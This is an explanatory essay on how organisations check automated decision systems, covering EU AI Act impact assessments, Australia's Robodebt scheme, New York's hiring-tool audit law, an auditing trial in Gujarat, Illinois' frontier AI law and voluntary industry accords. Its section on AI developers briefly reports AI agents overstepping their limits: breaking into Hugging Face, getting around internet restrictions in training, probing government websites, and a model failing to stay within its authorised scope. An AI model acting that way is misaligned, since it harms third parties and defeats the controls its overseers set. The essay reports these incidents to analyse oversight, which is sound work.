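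Mondaq's article on AI controls warns of committees that have formal authority over high-risk systems but learn of them only after launch. It suggests checking every control for eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. The trigger is easy to overlook, and a committee that reviews only new systems may never see a major update to an old one.

An organisation can take much of this structure from existing frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, including policies, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrections. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets them, but the certificate does not show whether its caseworkers catch errors. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and has no certificate. It divides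 the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its main addition is "measure", which involves testing risks as well as assigning responsibility for them.

### What Article 27 requires in an impact assessment

*Article 27*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online text, requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* lists these deployers as public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants is therefore exempt, although the system is high-risk.

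The assessment has six parts, shown here with examples from the benefits office:

1. *The processes in which the deployer will use the system*: recommendations on all new claims except disability claims.
2. *The period and frequency of use*: every working day, for about 10,000 claims a month.
3. *The people and groups it is likely to affect*: claimants, and also their partners and children.
4. *The specific risks of harm to them*: wrongful refusals of people with irregular incomes, who may then fall behind with the rent.
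5. *The human oversight measures*: who reviews which claims, on what screen and for how long.
6. *What the deployer will do if the risks materialise*: the stop plan, the panel's powers and the appeals process.

The office must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when any part goes out of date. But it doesn't need the authority's approval before it starts using the system. The fifth part of the assessment requires only a description of the oversight, so an office could accurately describe reviewers who have one minute per claim without mentioning that they catch only 5% of the errors. The office should attach the results of its seeded tests.

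The list of harms can also be too narrow. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that others are at stake too.

### How Robodebt passed every check

These parts achieve little if officials conceal or ignore what they learn, as happened with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that gave its staff targets for debt notices. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 under four successive names, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays the benefits. An inventory that listed each name as a new system would not have linked the later versions to complaints about the earlier ones.

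Robodebt was an automated rule system and used no machine learning. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) calls the algorithm comparatively simple and its harms entirely predictable. The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a similar system in Europe might fall outside the Act. The benefits office should therefore list every automated tool that affects claims, whether or not it counts as AI.

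*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the overview from the royal commission's report on Australia's Robodebt scheme. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The scheme instead took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared, and high enough to reduce her benefit, the system inferred that she owed money.

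Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The system averages this to A$500 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She receives a bill for A$2,275 plus a 10% penalty, about A$2,500 in total, although she owes nothing.

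Compliance officers had long reviewed mismatches between tax and benefit records manually. Each year they examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact figures. The new scheme aimed to examine 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken the officers 43 years at their old pace. The expected savings depended on removing the officers from most cases.

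The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. If someone didn't respond, the system could average their income, even if the letter had gone to an old address. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

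*The warnings.* The commission's account contains at least seven points at which officials or ministers could have stopped the scheme.

| When | What they had learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, doubted that averaging was lawful | Human Services continued to develop the idea |
| February to March 2015 | A briefing told ministers that the law would have to change | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and claimed that no new law was necessary; Cabinet approved it |
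| 2015 to 2016 | Most people in the pilots did not respond | The department launched the online system without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and welfare groups reported plainly wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| From early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about its legality | Officials gave him a false explanation, and his April report did not question the legality |
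| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice rejected averaging | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March to September 2019 | Government lawyers, and then the Solicitor-General, concluded that averaging could not prove a debt | In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone |

Tribunals also cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunals did not publish.

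Early 2017 was probably the best chance to limit the damage, because the failures were already public. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about 929,000 of Robodebt's 1.15 million reviews, or 81%, came after that. Not every review produced a debt, but stopping then would have spared most of the people involved. Human Services paused the online system that January, then resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the commission found that the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy".

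The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015 and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* also reports about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022 and a further A$475 million in compensation, which a court approved in June 2026. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, and reports that some victims went without food or took their own lives. The package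 of measures that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several changes that would have made the warnings harder to suppress. It said that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law should go to Cabinet with the proposal, and that departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. It also said that managers should review and answer feedback from frontline staff, and that senior officials should be told of tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions. The benefits office could adopt all of these by sending legal doubts, staff warnings and lost appeals to its panel as well as to Holt.

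The government accepted all the Robodebt Royal Commission's formal recommendations, at least in principle. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. Ministers wanted savings, and the people who would have had to stop the scheme worked for them. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that the commission found even the departments' legal teams "compromised". A panel whose members all depend on the director for promotion could fail in the same way.

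### Who should have to prove that oversight works

Organisations usually have to show that they have human oversight before they use a system, but not that the oversight works. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found none that required agencies to test people and the algorithm together before using it. He argues that such policies give false reassurance and legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can promote an algorithm as better than its staff and then answer critics by pointing to the staff who check it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected.

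Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. That evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would publish the report, and could use the algorithm only after the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it.

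The benefits office's tests before launch would take about 600 hours of work and provide much of this evidence. But a strict burden of proof does harm if the existing process is worse than the new system. At the error rates assumed earlier for caseworkers and the system, each month of delay means 300 avoidable errors, and caseworkers don't have to meet the same burden. This is a good reason to test quickly rather than skip the test, because the office can't know either error rate until it has measured it.

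Robodebt exposes a different weakness in Green's proposal, because an accountable body, the Cabinet, approved the scheme on the basis of a document that concealed how it worked. Publication might have helped more than approval, since any lawyer who knew the benefits rules could have objected to averaging. Removing the compliance officers also caused much of the harm. Those officers had investigated each case themselves, which is a different job from checking a machine's answer, so the harm caused by their removal is only weak evidence against Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms.

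Johann Laux shares Green's doubts about overseers but reaches a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he borrows from democratic theory the idea that officials will sometimes fail and that institutions should be designed to limit the damage. He proposes six principles, which the examples apply to the benefits office.

- *Justification*: a caseworker names the document that settles a claim.
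- *Periodical mandates*: a reviewer's appointment expires unless the office renews it, for instance after a seeded test.
- *Collective decisions*: the panel, and not Holt alone, approves a restart after a serious fault.
- *Limited competence of institutions*: the team that runs the claims system can't change the audit thresholds.
- *Justiciability and accountability*: claimants can challenge decisions, and the people responsible have to answer for them.
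- *Transparency*: the office publishes its error rates and suspensions.

These measures don't require overseers who never fail, so they are more practical than searching for ideal reviewers. They also take time, and changing reviewers frequently would waste experience. Robodebt formally had several of these measures, including tribunals that could cancel debts and an Ombudsman who could investigate. Distrust has to extend to the managers who receive the findings, who could otherwise ignore them.

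Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. This is realistic for a bank that makes thousands of automated decisions a minute, since nobody could review them all. It also removes the temptation to blame the reviewer closest to a bad decision.

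Accountability works mostly because people expect consequences, but these can be slow or weak. The findings against the two Robodebt officials came 11 and nine years after their conduct. A named executive will take more care if she expects someone to discover failures soon, and discovering them soon requires the tests and records that Green and Laux call for. Naming an executive also does not remove the need for a reviewer where one wrong decision can make someone lose their home.

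### Whether AI developers can stop themselves

The benefits office can manage without its system for a few weeks, but an AI developer that stops training or cancels a release may lose customers and fall behind its competitors, so whoever has the power to order a stop there is under more pressure not to use it.

OpenAI used that power several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause, which covered its most capable models whenever they used tools in training, tests or operation.

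OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions were presumably expensive, which suggests that somebody at OpenAI can stop a project. The cancelled release is the more encouraging example, because the reported reason was a test result rather than an attack on another company. The training pauses came only after agents had escaped their limits.

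Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic then weakened this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

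The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead and the public may be no safer. But developers rarely have a large lead, so the exception could apply most of the time, and Anthropic itself judges whether it does. The company still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company can therefore stop without a pledge, and it can also break a pledge it has made. But the pledge gave outsiders a fixed standard for judging Anthropic's decisions, and they lost that standard in February.

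Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, compare versions of a published policy and read the incident reports a company chooses to release. They can't see whether all the relevant training stopped, whether staff went on using a shelved model internally, or who made the decision and against whose advice. Even the reason for a pause can be unclear. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

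To verify a pause, an outsider would need a signed order naming the models and activities it covers, records of computer use from before and after the pause, and conditions for restarting that the company wrote down in advance. OpenAI says it will resume when it is confident it has additional safeguards. Without agreed conditions, outsiders can't tell whether the company restarted because the safeguards work or because it was under too much pressure to keep waiting.

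## Adding checks from outside

Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's pauses because the company decides what they see. The benefits office's panel can see more, but members who work for the office may hesitate to tell the director that an expensive system doesn't work. An outside auditor risks less by saying so, if the office can't replace her with a more lenient one.

Such an auditor needs *access* to both refused and paid claims, the override logs and the list of seeded errors. She needs *competence* in both the benefit rules and some statistics. She also needs *independence*, meaning that she won't lose the next contract over a negative report. And a negative report must have a *consequence*, such as a suspension that the director can't quietly lift.

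An outside check can fail if it lacks just one of these. The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt was independent, but officials gave him a false explanation of the scheme's legality. Ofqual's advisory group could not change how the regulator applied its exam algorithm.

### New York's audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor each year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates about the tool. The notice must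 explain how to ask for a different assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%). The women's impact ratio is 0.7. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

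For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

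Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so these figures don't give a rate of non-compliance. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if employers rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer needs an audit if the tool's score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview and a CV count for 30% each, but not if the interview also counts for 40%. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

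An employer in New York can avoid an outside check by giving people a larger part in the decision, at least on paper. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, an employer could not avoid a check this way.

Some employers may also have withheld bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone who sues, and several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry believed that many tools on the market would score below that. In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two figures are closer than they look because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

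The published ratios are also uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio could range from 0.53 (if none advanced) to 1.2 (if all did). With this kind of calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

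About one in six audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some, a random number generator produced the scores, so they contained no information about the tool. An employer can also rely on data pooled from other employers, with little or none of its own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The vendor usually holds the model and its data, but the law puts no duties on vendors.

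### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 possible breaches. The department had not used its formal workbook for such checks or consulted the technical experts available to it in another city office.

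The department mostly waited for complaints, which often didn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never got to the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article by Timko and Schmidt from DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. Even with a perfect helpline, applicants who got no notice would be unlikely to complain.

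The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up ways to find unreported breaches. Sources disagree about whether it has the power to look for such breaches. *Null Compliance* describes the law as lacking proactive investigatory powers, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. This matters because all 32 companies had published an audit, so even a perfect check of them would have missed the employers that published nothing.

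WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department generally, after increases in its funding and staff, though hiring tools may not be its priority.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York employers choose their own auditors. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have withheld the failures, and published audits can't show which. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers could check whether auditors were lenient by comparing the auditors' findings with measurements of their own.

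Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors, at an average of about 24,000 rupees. That was well below the usual cost of taking all the required measurements, so auditors presumably skipped some of them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to a different system for two years:

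- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

In 29% of audits under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to do so. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports across the two, so it was not explained by better auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories.

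We can't tell from the trial which of the four changes mattered, because they were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each needs the others. An auditor can take higher pay and still please the factory if nobody repeats her readings, and repeating them does little if a reputation for leniency still wins her work. The factories also had reason to fear a bad report, since the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. Honest audits would probably change less under a law that sets no minimum standard.

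An audit of a new AI model's safety is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because two competent auditors may disagree about what counts as safe. But New York's bias audits are mostly arithmetic on hiring records, so a second team could easily repeat a fifth of the audits.

### Yearly audits of AI developers in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will check whether the developer complies with the new law, SB 315, and assess its internal controls. A developer that first qualifies after that date will have 90 days to meet the requirement. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of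 AI regulation* (2026). Outsiders can check revenue and computing power, so a developer has less room than a New York employer to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

Neither California nor New York State requires such audits in its law on advanced AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that SB 315 has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the reports. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also mentions rules on access. Developers must give staff an anonymous way to report problems and send them monthly updates. Staff reports could supply evidence that managers would prefer to keep from an auditor.

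The audit's usefulness depends largely on the standard the auditor applies. Each developer must publish its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on the law's framework requirements. A developer that sets itself easy tests and passes them might therefore get a clean report, although the law does list topics the framework must cover.

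The developer also picks and pays the auditor. Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company, but they can hardly exclude one who hopes to be hired again next year. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people harmed by a model can't sue under it.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, without waiting for a developer to hire an auditor. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever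 is higher.

This design does best on independence and consequences. Competence is less certain, because the Commission has to compete with the developers to hire people who can test such models.

National authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems, with three levels of fine:

| Breach | Maximum fine (for large companies, the higher amount) |
|---|---|
| Using AI in a way the Act bans | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
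| Breaking most other duties, including those on human oversight | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

Each member state decides whether and to what extent authorities can fine its public bodies, so the provider of the benefits system could face a fine of millions while the office faces none.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. They have 15 days after learning of one, 10 if someone has died, and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a fault that made a system refuse claimants of one nationality could qualify. A deployer that discovers an incident must inform the provider and the authority. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so it should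 have little effect before December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay.

By early October 2026, neither the Commission nor any national authority appeared to have announced a fine under the Act. The Commission had held its new powers for only two months, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of how it will use them.

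### Checks that companies accept voluntarily

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team that tests them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

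The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will meet to agree on standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage that leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026) summarizes the accord in three terms, including "police yourselves", in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

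Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company could notice a problem while a model is still in training, months before a yearly auditor would arrive. But she could also start to see things as her colleagues do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

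| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | What the employer and vendor provide | Publication; no duty to fix the tool |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, within rules on competence and conflicts | What the law's access rules cover | Publication; possible action by the attorney general |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | Measures up to withdrawal of the model; fines |
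| White House accord | The company | What the company agrees to | A report to the board committee; no legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | What the company agrees to | Whatever the company has promised; no legal penalty |

The best argument for voluntary checks is that they can start at once. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, and the capabilities of AI models can change a lot before then. A willing company can also open records that a legislator wouldn't have known to ask for. METR, for example, could study records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July and publish its findings by late August.

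But that investigation left out OpenAI's own response. A company that grants access voluntarily can limit it, or withdraw it when the findings become embarrassing. It can also drop the commitment, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and no authority can fine it for that.

Where checks are compulsory, as in New York and Illinois, the audited company can still choose its auditor. The Gujarat trial suggests that it matters a good deal who picks and pays the auditor. The companies that signed the accord could fix this weakness without waiting for a law, by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors.

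### An outside auditor for the benefits office

The benefits office could copy most of the Gujarat system. The national audit office, which checks the government's accounts, would assign an auditor and pay her a fixed fee. The ministry responsible for benefits shouldn't assign or pay the auditor, because it may be relying on the savings, as Australian ministers were with Robodebt.

The auditor re-examines 500 random decisions, including refusals, which takes 150 hours at 18 minutes each. A second team re-examines 100 of them without seeing her findings, adding 30 hours. If the team finds eight errors and she reported only four of them, she is probably missing about half of all errors. The audit office can then pay her less or stop using her.

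Since the office may be exempt from fines, the audit office and the director have to agree on another consequence before the audit begins. They could agree that if the system does more harm per claim than caseworkers did before its launch, the office has ten working days to return those claims to caseworkers. Only the audit office could extend that deadline. The auditor should publish her report the day the director receives it, so that nobody in the office can hold it back.
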